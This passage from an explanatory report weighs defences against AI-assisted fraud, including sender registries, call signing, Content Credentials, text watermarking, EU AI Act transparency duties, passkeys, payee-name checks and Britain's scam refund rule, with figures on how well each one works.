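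Text scams appear to make up a larger share of scams in Australia than in Singapore, so a register that removed fake names could prevent a larger share of them. Australians reported more than 77,000 text scams to the government's Scamwatch service in 2024, about 31% of all the scams reported. This can't be compared directly with the 2.5% share in Singapore's police figures, since Scamwatch also takes reports from people who lost nothing. Ireland chose a label close to Singapore's. Since July 2025, phones there have shown "Likely Scam" in place of unregistered names, according to ComReg's *Nuisance Communications Update*.

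For phone calls, the United States has a system closer to email authentication than to a registry. Since June 2021, the Federal Communications Commission has required large phone companies to sign calls under a standard called STIR/SHAKEN. The company where a call begins attaches a digital signature and one of three grades. An A means the company knows the customer and knows they may use the number displayed. A B means it knows the customer but not whether they may use the number. A C means it only passed on a call from elsewhere. The company at the other end checks the signature and can show the recipient that the number is verified.

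The signature works only while the call stays on internet-based networks, so older equipment along the route can lose it. It also proves less than a registered name does. A grade of A shows that the caller may use that number, but a fraudster can get an A by renting a number, so the recipient still has to know whose ten-digit number is on the screen.

Since December 2022, Singapore has taken a blunter approach to faked numbers, with its phone companies blocking calls from abroad that falsely display a Singapore number. IMDA counted about 700 million international calls with the +65 prefix in the first nine months of 2022 and 18 million in the same months of 2023, a fall of 97%. It judged 12 million of the 18 million to be fakes and blocked them.

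Fraudsters could still get real local numbers by paying people to register SIM cards or by setting up shell companies. Police disrupted more than 105,000 scam-related phone lines in 2025, over twice as many as the year before. Since February 2026, each person has been limited to ten postpaid SIM cards. Scams that began with a phone call fell by 49% in the first half of 2026, to 1,631. The police and the ministry do not attribute the fall to any single measure.

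The government plans to make official calls as recognisable as its texts by giving agencies a common number prefix, starting with a police pilot in late 2026. The prefix will help only if the phone network stops everyone else from displaying it. In 2021, the network did not stop others from sending texts under the name "OCBC". Major banks instead send a notification to the customer's banking app when they call. A customer who picks up and sees no notification has reason to hang up, provided that the bank sends one every time.

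## Signing and marking text: Content Credentials and watermarks

Email authentication and registered sender names tie a message to the channel it came through, so that evidence is lost when someone copies the text into a chat or saves it as a file. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to attach provenance to the content itself. Provenance is a verifiable record of who or what produced the content and how it changed.

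Digital signatures can show who vouches for a message, while watermarks in machine-written text address only whether a machine wrote it. The answer to one question doesn't settle the other, because a bank can vouch for a letter that a chatbot drafted, and a fraudster can write a letter without any AI.

### How Content Credentials work

The best-known standard for signed provenance comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The public knows it as Content Credentials. The group's specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, describes a signed record, called a manifest, and a way to decide which signers to trust. Suppose a bank sends a customer a PDF letter about a mortgage:

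1. The bank's software lists facts about the letter, such as the date and the program that produced it.
2. It computes a fingerprint of the letter, a short code that comes out completely different if anyone changes even one digit. The fingerprint goes into the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret key and attaches a certificate, in which another organisation confirms whose key it is.
4. The customer's software computes the fingerprint again and compares it with the one in the record. It then checks the signature, and whether the organisation behind the certificate is on a list of trusted issuers.

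If a fraudster changes the account number in the letter, the fingerprints no longer match. If they replace the fingerprint too, the signature check fails. They can still write their own letter and sign it with their own key. If their certificate comes from an issuer that isn't on the list, the customer's software will report an unknown signer. If it comes from a listed issuer but is in another name, every check succeeds, and the customer has to notice that the name isn't the bank's. Lookalike domains that pass DMARC create the same problem.

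C2PA's own list is also less useful against fraud than it sounds, because it is mainly meant for the makers of cameras, editing programs and AI tools. A valid record may show which program produced a letter, but not which user wrote it, so a fraudster with an ordinary copy of that program gets a genuine record. To prove that it sent a letter, a bank has to sign it in its own name, and the customer's software has to recognise that name.

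### What happens when text leaves the file

An image, video or PDF can store a record alongside its content. Plain text is only characters, so a paragraph copied from a signed PDF into an email loses its record. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) treats this as a fixed limit, on the grounds that free-form text "cannot transport metadata" (data stored alongside the content). For formats that can't hold a record, C2PA suggests keeping it in an online repository, but the recipient's software then needs a way to find it.

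Version 2.4 of the standard offers three ways to attach a record to text, according to the software page *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. A web page can hold the record, or a link to it, in its code. Structured text, such as a program's source code, can hold it in a comment. For plain text, the software turns the record into invisible characters that, according to the page, survive copying and pasting.

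Constable and Hadley (2026) explain how this works in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes 256 invisible characters called "variation selectors", which normally tell a font which version of a symbol to display. A byte also has 256 possible values, so the scheme can write each byte of the record as one variation selector.

If the characters survive copying, the Code's statement is too strong, but the method is still a poor fit for most messages. A signed record with its certificates usually runs to thousands of bytes. Even a compact record of 2,000 bytes would add 2,000 invisible characters, more than the number of visible characters in many emails, and would fill about 58 text messages if sent by SMS. The fingerprint also covers the whole text, so copying only one paragraph will cause a mismatch, as will an email program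 that removes unusual characters. Constable and Hadley had only recently learned of the scheme when they raised it with the committee that maintains Unicode, and they made no recommendation for or against it.

Email needs Content Credentials less than other text, because DKIM already signs messages on their way between servers. A signature on the content could still help if a fraudster takes over a supplier's mailbox. The fraudster can send mail that passes DKIM, but couldn't sign an invoice if the supplier kept its signing key on a separate device.

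### If genuine senders signed everything

A missing signature means little while most genuine messages are unsigned. Supporters of signing can reply that it will mean more once most genuine senders sign. The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 messages, 200 of them fraudulent, and assumes that no fraudster can sign as the organisation they imitate.

| Share of genuine messages with a signature | Unsigned messages | Chance that an unsigned message is a fraud |
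|---|---|---|
| 10% | 920 | 22% |
| 50% | 600 | 33% |
| 90% | 280 | 71% |
| 99% | 208 | 96% |

Even when half of all genuine messages are signed, two out of three unsigned messages are still genuine. The argument for signing is sound, but people cannot safely reject unsigned mail in general until nearly everyone signs.

If a bank signs every message it sends, its customers can treat any unsigned message in its name as fraudulent, even if other organisations don't sign theirs. The rule that Singapore's banks adopted on links works the same way. But customers have to know that the bank always signs, and their mail or chat program has to show the result of the signature check clearly. BIMI logos need a similar effort from senders, and few have made it.

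### How a text watermark works

A text watermark is a pattern in a language model's choice of words. Readers can't see it, but a program with the secret key can test for it. Google uses one called SynthID-Text in its Gemini models and described the method in the journal *Nature* in 2024.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability and draws one at random. SynthID-Text instead draws several candidates and uses a secret key and the few preceding tokens to give each one a score of 0 or 1. It then runs a knockout tournament between the candidates, in which the higher score wins each match and a coin flip decides ties. To anyone without the key, the scores look random.

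Suppose the model has written "Your parcel will arrive" and is choosing between three words. In the simplest tournament, the system draws two candidates and plays one match:

| Next word | Model's own probability | Score from the key | Probability after the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| soon | 50% | 0 | 25% |
| today | 30% | 1 | 45% |
| shortly | 20% | 1 | 30% |

"Soon" can win only if both draws produce it, which happens 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5). The words with a score of 1 therefore appear 75% of the time, up from 50%. The key produces different scores after different preceding words. If "soon" had a 1 and the other two words a 0, its probability would rise to 75%. The two cases average out to 50%, the model's original probability for "soon", so the watermark does not make any word more likely overall. Google compared nearly 20 million marked and unmarked Gemini responses, and users rated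 the two kinds about equally.

To test a text, the detector doesn't need the language model. It uses the key to work out the score of each word that appears, and then counts the ones. In unmarked text, about half of the words score 1. In marked text the share is higher, though not by much where the model had little choice about the next word. If 60% of the words in marked text score 1, the strength of the evidence depends heavily on length:

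| Length of text | Words that score 1 in a typical marked text | Chance of at least that many in unmarked text |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 12 | 25% |
| 100 words | 60 | 3% |
| 400 words | 240 | about 0.004% |

A 400-word letter would give nearly conclusive evidence, while a 20-word text message would give almost none. The real system runs many rounds, each with its own scores, so it gets more evidence from each word than this example does, but short texts are still the hardest to test.

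### How well detection works

Independent results are weaker than the example suggests. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tested whether a court could rely on three watermarking methods. For one of them, a version of SynthID from the research toolkit MarkLLM, the detector found the mark in only 20% of marked texts and wrongly reported one in 5.4% of unmarked texts.

Suppose a model that adds the mark wrote half of a large pile of texts. At those rates, the detector would flag about 127 in every 1,000 texts, of which 100 would be marked and 27 would not. A flagged text would therefore have a 79% chance of being marked, but the detector would miss 400 of the 500 marked texts. These figures describe a toolkit's settings and may not apply to Google's own detector, which could do much better. They still show that a method's name is a poor guide to how reliable a particular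 version is.

Rewording usually removes the watermark. It removed SynthID from 58 of the 59 texts where the detector had first found it, and *VOW* (2026) reports that none of the schemes it tested stayed reliably detectable after paraphrasing.

A negative result is even less informative. Each detector checks for the marks of particular systems, so a text with no SynthID mark may have come from a person or from a model that uses another watermark or none. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) names Apple, Nvidia and OpenAI among the companies Google has worked with on SynthID, which could let one detector cover more systems. But SynthID also marks images, audio and video, and Massin doesn't say which of these companies mark text.

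### What European law requires of text

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act now makes marks of this kind compulsory and sets out who must disclose the use of AI, and to whom. Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU* (2026) reported that it took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies whose generative systems were already on the market had until 2 December to begin marking their output. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026), a Polish report from 2 August, lists text among the kinds of content covered.

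Three of the article's duties matter for messages:

- Companies that provide AI systems which talk to people have to make sure that those people know they are dealing with AI.
- Companies that provide systems which generate text, images, audio or video have to mark the output in a form that software can read, and offer a way to detect the mark.
- Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest have to label it visibly, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

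The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these duties. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. Companies can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which is voluntary. By the end of July it had 190 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. A company that breaks Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies.

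Put together, the guidelines and the Code lead to quite different results for different kinds of text:

| Text | Hidden mark | Visible notice |
|---|---|---|
| A 500-word email that a chatbot wrote and a person sent | Yes | No |
| A short text message that a chatbot wrote | No | No, if a person sent it |
| A person's own email after AI corrected the grammar or translated it | No | No |
| A long email that an AI agent wrote and sent by itself | Yes | Yes |
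| An AI summary on a newspaper's website that no editor checked | Yes, if long enough | Yes |

The first row covers much ordinary office mail. The European Commission doesn't count private correspondence as published, even when people write it for work, so the sender doesn't have to label it. The second row covers most text messages and many phishing emails. The Code exempts "very short text" from watermarking, which the law firm Freshfields takes to mean anything under 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words.

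The grammar exception protects people who write in a second language, because correcting spelling or grammar doesn't make their message count as AI-generated. It doesn't cover AI rewrites that change a text's style, structure and meaning. Corrections and rewrites can be hard to separate in practice, because many people ask a chatbot to "improve" an email without saying how much to change.

The Code requires files, including PDFs, Word documents and web pages, to contain both a watermark and digitally signed metadata. An invoice that an AI system produces as a PDF should therefore contain a signed record, possibly in the C2PA format. But the record only has to indicate that AI generated or altered the document. A customer could easily take a valid signature as proof that the supplier sent the invoice, when it may only show which AI company's software made it. Companies can add more, such as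 the name of the AI system and the time. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, reads the Code as encouraging publishers who want to add more information to use an extension of C2PA.

The watermark will be of little direct use to ordinary email recipients. Companies may restrict their detectors for free-form text to verified experts, such as authorities, journalists and researchers, because the results can mislead. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. Until then, even an expert may have to try one company's detector after another.

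### What a mark says about fraud

The European Commission states in its guidelines that the marking duty focuses on how content came about, "not on who created the content". Companies shouldn't process information about the creator for this purpose, which sensibly protects privacy. A mark therefore can't show whether a letter came from a bank or a fraudster.

A mark could still help if fraudsters used AI more often than honest senders. An earlier example assumed that language models wrote 60% of the frauds and 40% of the genuine messages, which would be 120 frauds and 320 genuine messages out of 1,000. Suppose now that every honest sender's AI tool adds a mark and that a detector never makes a mistake. The result then depends on which models the fraudsters choose:

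| Share of AI-written frauds with a mark | Chance of fraud if marked | Chance of fraud if unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27% | 14% |
| Half | 16% | 23% |
| None | 0% | 29% |

In the first row, a mark is a weak warning. In the second, a marked message is safer than average, because honest people follow the rules and some fraudsters don't. In the third, a mark would be proof of honesty, and fraudsters would have a reason to switch back to a marked model. Because they can switch freely at any time, the mark can't work as a costly signal of either honesty or fraud.

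Fraudsters can easily find models that don't add marks. The smaller models that personalised the Braunschweig emails ran on the researchers' own computers, where nobody else could add a watermark. The AI Act also covers open-source systems, but under the guidelines a developer who publishes only a model, not a finished system, has no marking duty. A fraudster who builds a mail-writing program from such a model would probably count as its provider and so have the duty to mark, but would be very unlikely to carry it out. If mail programs showed the marks, the penalty that readers attach to known AI use would therefore fall mainly on honest senders.

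Watermarks are more useful for analyzing large collections of text than for checking a single message. A social media platform can use them to find large numbers of machine-written posts, and a researcher can use them to estimate how much of a collection a company's model wrote. Both uses can tolerate errors on individual items, but someone deciding whether to pay an invoice can't. Both also depend on people not trying to avoid the watermark.

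### AI agents that write for someone

It is harder to tell who vouches for a message when a program sends it. AI agents can now manage someone's correspondence, make bookings and negotiate contracts. The European Commission says in its guidelines that an agent that deals with people must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider can't predict whether the agent will deal with people, it must design the agent to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be doing so.

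An email from an AI agent might have an AI label at the top. No label is required on an email that an AI drafted if a person properly reviewed and sent it, so a missing label doesn't show that a person wrote the words. The requirement to name the person behind the agent is also the Commission's interpretation, since Article 50 itself requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system.

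A label of this kind helps prevent fraud only if the recipient can verify it. Anyone can write "I am an AI assistant acting for your supplier", just as anyone can type a bank's name into an email's From line. The Commission therefore mentions verifiable credentials as an option. The EU's digital identity wallets, which hold official documents electronically, and its proposed business wallets could store a signed statement of who an agent is and what it is allowed to do.

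Suppose a supplier lets an agent send invoices but not change bank details. The supplier would issue a signed statement of those limits, which the agent would attach to its messages. The customer's software could then check the signature and reject a message about new bank details, even if it really came from the supplier's agent. A signature on an ordinary email can't do this because it identifies the sender but not what the sender is allowed to do. But both sides need compatible software, and the customer still has to know which signature belongs to the supplier.

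Identifying agents and the people they act for reduces privacy. Someone might have an agent ask a clinic about a treatment, or a rival employer about a vacancy, because they don't want to give their name yet. Under the Commission's reading, the agent has to name them in its first message. If the agent shows the same credential everywhere, recipients could also compare records and work out whom it has contacted. A wallet could limit this by revealing only what a recipient needs, such as the agent's permission to make a booking. That is enough to reserve a restaurant table, but a customer who receives an invoice has to know exactly who is asking for money.

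Under the guidelines, a company that adds a hidden mark to a text should leave out who wrote it, but an agent that sends the same text has to say whom it represents. Only the agent's disclosure helps detect impersonation, and it is also more intrusive than the mark.

### Proving that the sender is a person

A different proposal aims to show that there is a person behind an account without revealing who that person is. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a credential issued by a government or another trusted organisation. An issuer would give each person only one, and the person could use it with different services without those services being able to link their activity.

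A person would first prove to the issuer that they exist and haven't already received a credential, perhaps by showing an identity document. They would keep the credential on their phone. When a mail service asked for proof, the phone would use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The service would learn that the user holds a valid credential and would receive a pseudonym that stays the same on that service but differs on others.

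A fraudster is a person too, so the credential isn't evidence of honesty, but it can limit the scale of fraud. If a mail service let each credential holder write to 100 strangers a day, a campaign that reached a million people in one day would need 10,000 credentials. Without the limit, one fraudster with a language model could open thousands of accounts and write to all of them.

How well this would work depends on how much it costs to borrow a credential. Some people would probably rent theirs out, just as people in Singapore registered SIM cards for fraudsters. A low limit would make large campaigns more expensive, but it wouldn't hinder someone who needs only one credential to deceive a single accountant. The credential also wouldn't prove that a person had written the message, since its holder could let an AI agent use it.

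The privacy protection limits only what services learn. The issuer still has to check identities, and some issuers might use biometric data such as iris scans, which people cannot change after a leak. Adler and colleagues warn about unequal access and the power issuers could gain. People without documents could lose access to services that begin to demand a credential. People who now write anonymously, such as whistleblowers, would have to trust that the cryptography works and that the issuer never helps services identify them.

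The one-per-person rule also causes trouble after a theft. The victim needs a new credential, and the issuer has to cancel the old one so the thief can't keep using it. Both credentials will work at any service that hasn't been notified of the cancellation. But a service that can recognise the cancelled credential may also be able to connect it to the victim's past activity there, so designers have to choose carefully how much each service can see.

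## Checking the login and the payment: passkeys and payee names

Signatures, sender names and watermarks concern the message. A fraudster who gets past them still needs the recipient to act, usually by logging in or sending money, and banks can check that action. A passkey stops a fake website from obtaining a usable login, and a payee-name check warns people when the account they are about to pay seems to belong to someone other than the named payee. Neither check examines the message, so fluent writing doesn't help a fraudster pass either one.

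### How a passkey works

A password is a secret that the customer shares with the bank, so a fraudster only has to get the customer to type it into a fake page. The one-time codes that banks send by text have the same weakness, because a fraudster can collect a code on a fake page and enter it on the real site before it expires.

With a passkey, the customer has no secret to type. When they set one up at mybank.example, their phone or computer creates a secret key and a matching public key, as for a digital signature. It stores the secret key together with the bank's domain and sends the bank only the public key. Each login then works like this:

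1. The bank's server sends the customer's browser a challenge, which is a long random number that it hasn't used before.
2. The browser passes the challenge to the device, along with the domain of the page that is open.
3. The device looks for a passkey for that domain and asks the customer to approve its use with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN.
4. The device signs the challenge and the domain together, using the secret key.
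5. The bank checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the challenge and the domain are its own.

Because the challenge is new each time, a criminal who records one login can't replay it. A criminal who steals the bank's customer database gets only public keys, which can't sign anything.

Suppose a fraudster builds a perfect copy of the bank's website at the lookalike domain mybank-alerts.example. A customer follows a link there, believes the page is real and tries to sign in with their passkey. The browser passes that domain to the device, which has no passkey for it, so the login fails.

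The fraudster might try to relay the login by fetching a challenge from the real bank and presenting it on the fake page. But browsers don't let a page on one domain request a passkey that belongs to another. Even if a faulty browser allowed it, the signed response would contain the fraudster's domain, and the bank would reject it.

The browser compares the site's address exactly with the one the passkey was created for, so a lookalike address doesn't help a fraudster. A fraudster also can't talk the customer into reading the key out over the phone, because the customer never sees it.

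### How many logins use passkeys

The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind the passkey standard, estimates that 5 billion passkeys are in use. Its survey of 11,000 consumers in ten countries found that 75% had enabled a passkey on at least one account and 49% used them regularly where they could.

In the FIDO Alliance's *Passkey Index* (2025), which uses data from member companies, 93% of accounts could have a passkey, 36% had one, and 26% of sign-ins used one. These companies have invested in passkeys, so the share of sign-ins that use them is probably smaller across all websites.

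Convenience may increase passkey use. The FIDO Alliance reports that, at the same companies, passkey logins took 8.5 seconds on average and succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 31.2 seconds and 63% for other methods. Employers are further behind. Biometric Update's *Passkey adoption stalls at scale despite strong interest, new study shows* reports that 93% of organisations have started to adopt passkeys but only 13% have deployed them at scale.

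A third of consumers reported a compromised account in the past year, according to the *2026 FIDO Report* (Bhargava, 2026). That figure covers accounts with and without passkeys, so it doesn't measure how much passkeys help prevent takeovers. A useful test would compare takeover rates for accounts that accept only a passkey with rates for similar accounts that also accept a password.

### Ways around a passkey

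The largest gap in passkey protection is the password that many accounts keep as a fallback. A fake page can leave out the passkey button, or claim that passkeys are temporarily unavailable, and ask for the password instead. If the bank still accepts that password, the passkey does not protect the account, though a customer used to signing in with a fingerprint may find the request odd.

Even if a bank switches passwords off, it still needs a way to let in customers who have lost their devices. If it emails them a link or has them call a help desk, a fraudster can attack the email account or call and claim to have lost a phone. Many passkeys also synchronise between devices through an Apple or Google account, so their safety depends partly on how well that account resists the same attacks.

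Criminals can also attack after the login. A website gives the browser a token that keeps the customer signed in from page to page, and malicious software on the customer's computer can copy it. The thief can then use the customer's session. The website can limit the damage by asking for the passkey again before each payment.

Passkeys don't prevent fraud in which the customer logs in and approves the payment. In a version common in France, a caller posing as the bank's fraud team warns of a suspicious payment and asks the customer to approve it in the app to cancel it, but the approval sends the money.

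This kind of fraud grew after European banks began to require two independent proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint, for most online payments. In *Strengthening the security of European payments* (2026), Beau credits that requirement with halving fraud on online card payments in France between 2018 and 2025, and describes a surge since 2021 in frauds that manipulate the payer. The French payments observatory (OSMP), in its *Rapport annuel de l'Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement 2025* (2026), estimates losses to manipulation at €516 million in 2025, up 34% in a year.

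That estimate is approximate because OSMP adds up all fraudulent card payments that passed strong authentication and all fraudulent online banking transfers. Some of those transfers probably involved stolen logins, which passkeys could have prevented. But other countries show a similar pattern. In Latvia, 89% of fraudulent electronic payments in 2025 had passed secure authentication, according to Latvijas Banka's *Fraud in Payments* (2026). In Ireland, manipulation of payers accounted for 67% of the money lost to credit-transfer fraud, up from 46% a year earlier, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025*.

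One defence is a simple rule, like the one Singapore's banks adopted on links. Banque de France's *À l'occasion de son dixième anniversaire, l'Observatoire salue la maîtrise globale* (2026) reminds customers that a bank never needs them to do anything to stop a suspicious payment. Anyone who asks them to do so is therefore a fraudster, however convincing the call.

### How a payee-name check works

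For a long time most banks didn't compare the name on a transfer with the name on the account, though many people assume that banks do. They sent the money to whatever account number the payer had typed. In its 2023 recommendations, OSMP asked French banks that didn't check names to tell customers that the name field was only for their own records.

A fraudster could therefore send a copy of a real supplier's invoice with one number changed. Britain's name check, Confirmation of Payee, and the European Union's Verification of Payee both target this trick. The large British banks introduced theirs from 2020, and the EU's became compulsory for euro transfers on 9 October 2025. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) describes the exchange, which here follows a payment to a builder called John Smith:

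1. The payer enters the name and the account number.
2. The payer's bank sends both to the bank that holds the account and asks whether they belong together.
3. That bank gives one of four answers. "Match" means that the account belongs to John Smith. "Close match" means that the names differ slightly, for example because the payer typed "Jon Smith", and the payer sees the real name. "No match" means that the account is in a different name. The fourth answer is that the bank couldn't make the check.
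4. The payer decides whether to go ahead.

A passkey login at a fake site simply fails, whereas the name check only gives advice, and the payer can ignore it.

### Why so many warnings are false

Genuine payments often trigger a warning, because people type nicknames or know a business by a name that isn't on its account. In an early pilot at the British bank Lloyds, 72% of checks returned a match, 13% a close match and 15% no match, according to the blog Frank on Fraud. ABBL's *Verification of Payee* reports 60%, 19% and 14% for Luxembourg, where the other 7% could not be checked.

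By a rough estimate, few British payee-name warnings concern scams. The UK Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week* reports more than 2 million name checks a day, or about 60 million a month. If 15% give no match, payers see about 9 million no-match warnings a month. Victims make about 35,000 scam payments a month, so even if every one triggered a warning, only about 1 warning in 260 would concern a scam.

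The average scam payment is about £840, so the expected loss behind a typical warning is only around £3. People understandably click past a warning on a small payment to someone they know. The warning deserves far more attention on a large invoice with new bank details, but its wording is the same.

Surveys suggest that many people take little notice of their bank's warnings. Only 24% would recognise that "no match" could mean a scam, according to a Lloyds survey reported in Finextra's *Millions of Brits risking fraud by ignoring Confirmation of Payee warnings*. A third of British adults say they read their bank's fraud warnings before paying, FF News reports.

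How often people override a "no match" is harder to establish. Australian Payments Plus' *Banks hit major milestones as scam-fighting technology stops thousands of risky transfers* (2026) reports that one bank's customers abandoned more than 450,000 payments after a "no match". More than 10,000 of these, about 2%, were going to accounts on a list kept by the Australian Financial Crimes Exchange. But Australian Payments Plus doesn't say how many customers saw a "no match" and paid anyway.

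French data suggest that many people continue with a transfer without a full or partial name match, or correct the name and try again. After a month, about 80% of 180 million checks had produced a match or partial match, and some 36 million had not. Yet Natixis' *Verification of Payee* found little change in the volume of transfers.

### What the checks have achieved

The Lloyds pilot is the most direct measure of the effect on fraud. Over five weeks and more than 4 million payments, the rate of payment fraud was 31% lower among customers who received the name check than among those who didn't. If Lloyds didn't assign customers at random, some of the gap may come from differences between the two groups. Fraudsters also had no time to adapt.

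Banca d'Italia (2026) reports that the share of money in instant transfers that was lost to fraud fell by 38% between the first and second halves of 2025, from about 0.045% to 0.028%. It credits this partly to measures that banks took under the new EU rules, including the name check. But the check was compulsory for only the last 12 weeks of the year, and the rate had already fallen from about 0.060% in the second half of 2024. Some of the later fall would probably have happened anyway.

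In France, fraud on transfers from online banking rose by 54% in 2025, but this is a poor test of the payee name check, which applied for less than three months of that year. The check offers little protection against scammers posing as a bank's fraud team, because they can tell the customer to expect a warning.

Name checks probably do more against mistakes than against fraud. Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* (2026) reports a survey in which 68% of people had noticed the new check. Half of those, or about a third of the population within five months, said it or a similar service had helped prevent an incorrect transfer. These are people's recollections, and some may have counted a harmless spelling difference as a wrong transfer.

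### How fraudsters adapt

A payee name match proves only that the account has the name the payer typed, much as a DMARC pass proves only which domain sent an email. In a purchase scam, a dishonest seller can give the real name on the account, and the buyer's bank will report a match. FICO's *Confirmation of Payee Might Not Stop Push Payment Fraud* points out that names aren't unique, so a criminal can also open an account with the same name as the person they impersonate, or a similar one.

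When the payee name doesn't match the account, a plausible excuse may still persuade someone to pay. A fraudster can explain that the company uses its parent firm's account, and a language model can write that explanation as fluently as it wrote the invoice.

Fraudsters can also choose banks that don't offer the check. When it was less widespread in Britain, Lloyds found that transfers involving firms without it were up to 100 times more likely to end in a fraud report. That figure doesn't measure how much safer the check made other transfers, because criminals had a reason to gather at firms without it, and those firms may have had weaker controls in general. Britain has since extended the check to more than 99% of transfers on Faster Payments, its main system for instant transfers.

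Companies often pay many suppliers at once from a single file, and they may opt out of the EU's payee-name check for these files. At one large bank, customers opted out for 80% of ordinary transfer files in January 2026, according to Deutsche Bank's *Verification of Payee* (2026). Fake invoices target the supplier payments in these files, so companies that opt out depend on their own approval procedures.

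### Britain's refund rule

Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into making a payment. Reuters reporter Seers wrote in June 2026 that no other country required this. Members of the earlier voluntary code refunded 68% of the money their customers lost to APP fraud in 2023, compared with 17% at other firms.

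Suppose a customer sends £2,000 to a fraudster's account at another bank. The customer's bank must refund them, normally within five working days, but may keep back up to £100. It then recovers half of the refund from the receiving bank. If it keeps back the full £100, the customer gets £1,900 and each bank pays £950. In Singapore, the same customer would get nothing under the loss-sharing framework, because it covers only unauthorised transactions.

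The British rule has a limit of £85,000 per claim. It covers individuals, very small businesses and charities, but excludes international payments and transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges. A bank can also refuse a claim from a customer who was too careless, unless a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, compared the rule's first year with 2023:

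| | Before (April to December 2023) | After (October 2024 to September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Scam payments per month | about 39,600 | about 34,700 |
| Scam losses per £1 million sent | £181 | £116 |
| Share of losses refunded* | 54% | 65% |

\* Refund data cover slightly different months.

After adjusting for the time of year, the total value of scams was about 21% (£73 million a year) lower. The regulator's own refund figure is higher, at 88% of losses, or £316 million, in the first 18 months (PSR, 2026), but it excludes claims that the rule doesn't cover.

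UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, reported by contrast that losses to APP fraud rose by 19% in 2025. It counts a scam when a bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier counts it on the day of the payment. Frontier's method is better for judging the rule, because a claim closed in 2025 may concern a payment made before the rule existed. But to compare like with like, Frontier included only scams that victims reported within six months, and investment scams can take 18 months to come to light. The 21% fall is therefore weak evidence about investment scams.

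The rule applied to all banks at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. The best evidence that it caused the fall is the pattern across banks. The rate fell by between 52% and 94% at the five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size, while the largest fall among the five that had received the least was 23%. This fits the new incentive, though firms with unusually bad results tend to improve somewhat anyway.

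Some of the fraud may also have moved to international payments, which the rule doesn't cover. Losses on those payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier puts the extra cost to banks of preventing fraud and handling claims at £44 million to £56 million a year, less than the £73 million reduction. If the rule caused the entire international increase, and also reduced the scams that victims have yet to report, the net result would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier thinks the true result is better, since fraud would probably have grown without the rule.

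### Do refunds make people careless?

Someone who expects a refund has less reason to read a warning or check an account number. Banks can refuse to refund careless customers, but they did so in only about 3% of claims. This is weak evidence that customers stayed careful, because banks told Frontier that the standard is hard to apply even when they think a customer was careless.

Awareness is a better guide, since people can't become careless because of a rule they have never heard of. In January 2025, only 24% of consumers knew that the rule existed, and only half of scam victims asked for their money back. Low awareness explains why the first year showed no sign of the problem, but it is less reassuring about later years, when more people may know.

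The regulator's *Fraud prevention is key* release reports that 43% of victims set up extra security features afterwards, and PSR's *International Fraud Awareness Week* reports that refunded victims feel more vigilant. But both findings are about victims, who have just had a frightening lesson, and the objection is mainly about people who haven't yet lost money.

The number of scam payments rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mostly in low-value cases such as fake online purchases. Careless shopping could explain the rise, but so could fraudsters splitting one payment into several, and Frontier found some evidence of such splitting. Banks may also keep back £100 of a refund, so a person who loses £60 may get nothing and has less reason to take chances on small purchases.

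### Why the party that pays matters

The bank that holds the payee's account has to answer each name check, but the immediate benefit goes to a payer at another bank. A bank that loses nothing when its customer turns out to be a fraudster has little financial reason to do this work. This helps explain why Britain's regulator and the EU made the check compulsory.

Before the refund rule, receiving banks generally paid nothing towards refunds. Once they owed half, firms reported putting more effort into finding "mule" accounts, which criminals use to collect and pass on stolen money. One firm that had not signed the voluntary code called the rule "the main driver behind the investment". Its chief executive led a review, and the firm added fraud detection software, delays on risky payments and clearer messages when a payee's name didn't match.

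European rules give banks different incentives. Under OSMP's recommendations, French banks should immediately refund a disputed payment that lacked strong authentication, even if the customer was grossly negligent. If the payment passed strong authentication, the bank may refuse a refund when it has enough evidence that the customer authorised the payment or was grossly negligent. Banks therefore have more to gain from strong logins than from stopping payments that deceived customers approve. Customers across Europe bore about 85% of credit-transfer fraud losses in 2024, according to Electronic Payments International. Beau expects the EU's forthcoming Payment Services Regulation to define who is liable when a fraudster poses as someone else.

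Britain's rule also makes only banks refund victims. UK Finance objects that most scams start online or over the phone. It represents the firms that pay, so it has an interest in sharing the bill, but the argument that applies to receiving banks also applies to social media companies. A company that earns money from a fraudulent advertisement and pays none of the resulting losses has less reason to check who placed it.

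## Confirming by another channel: the Arup fraud

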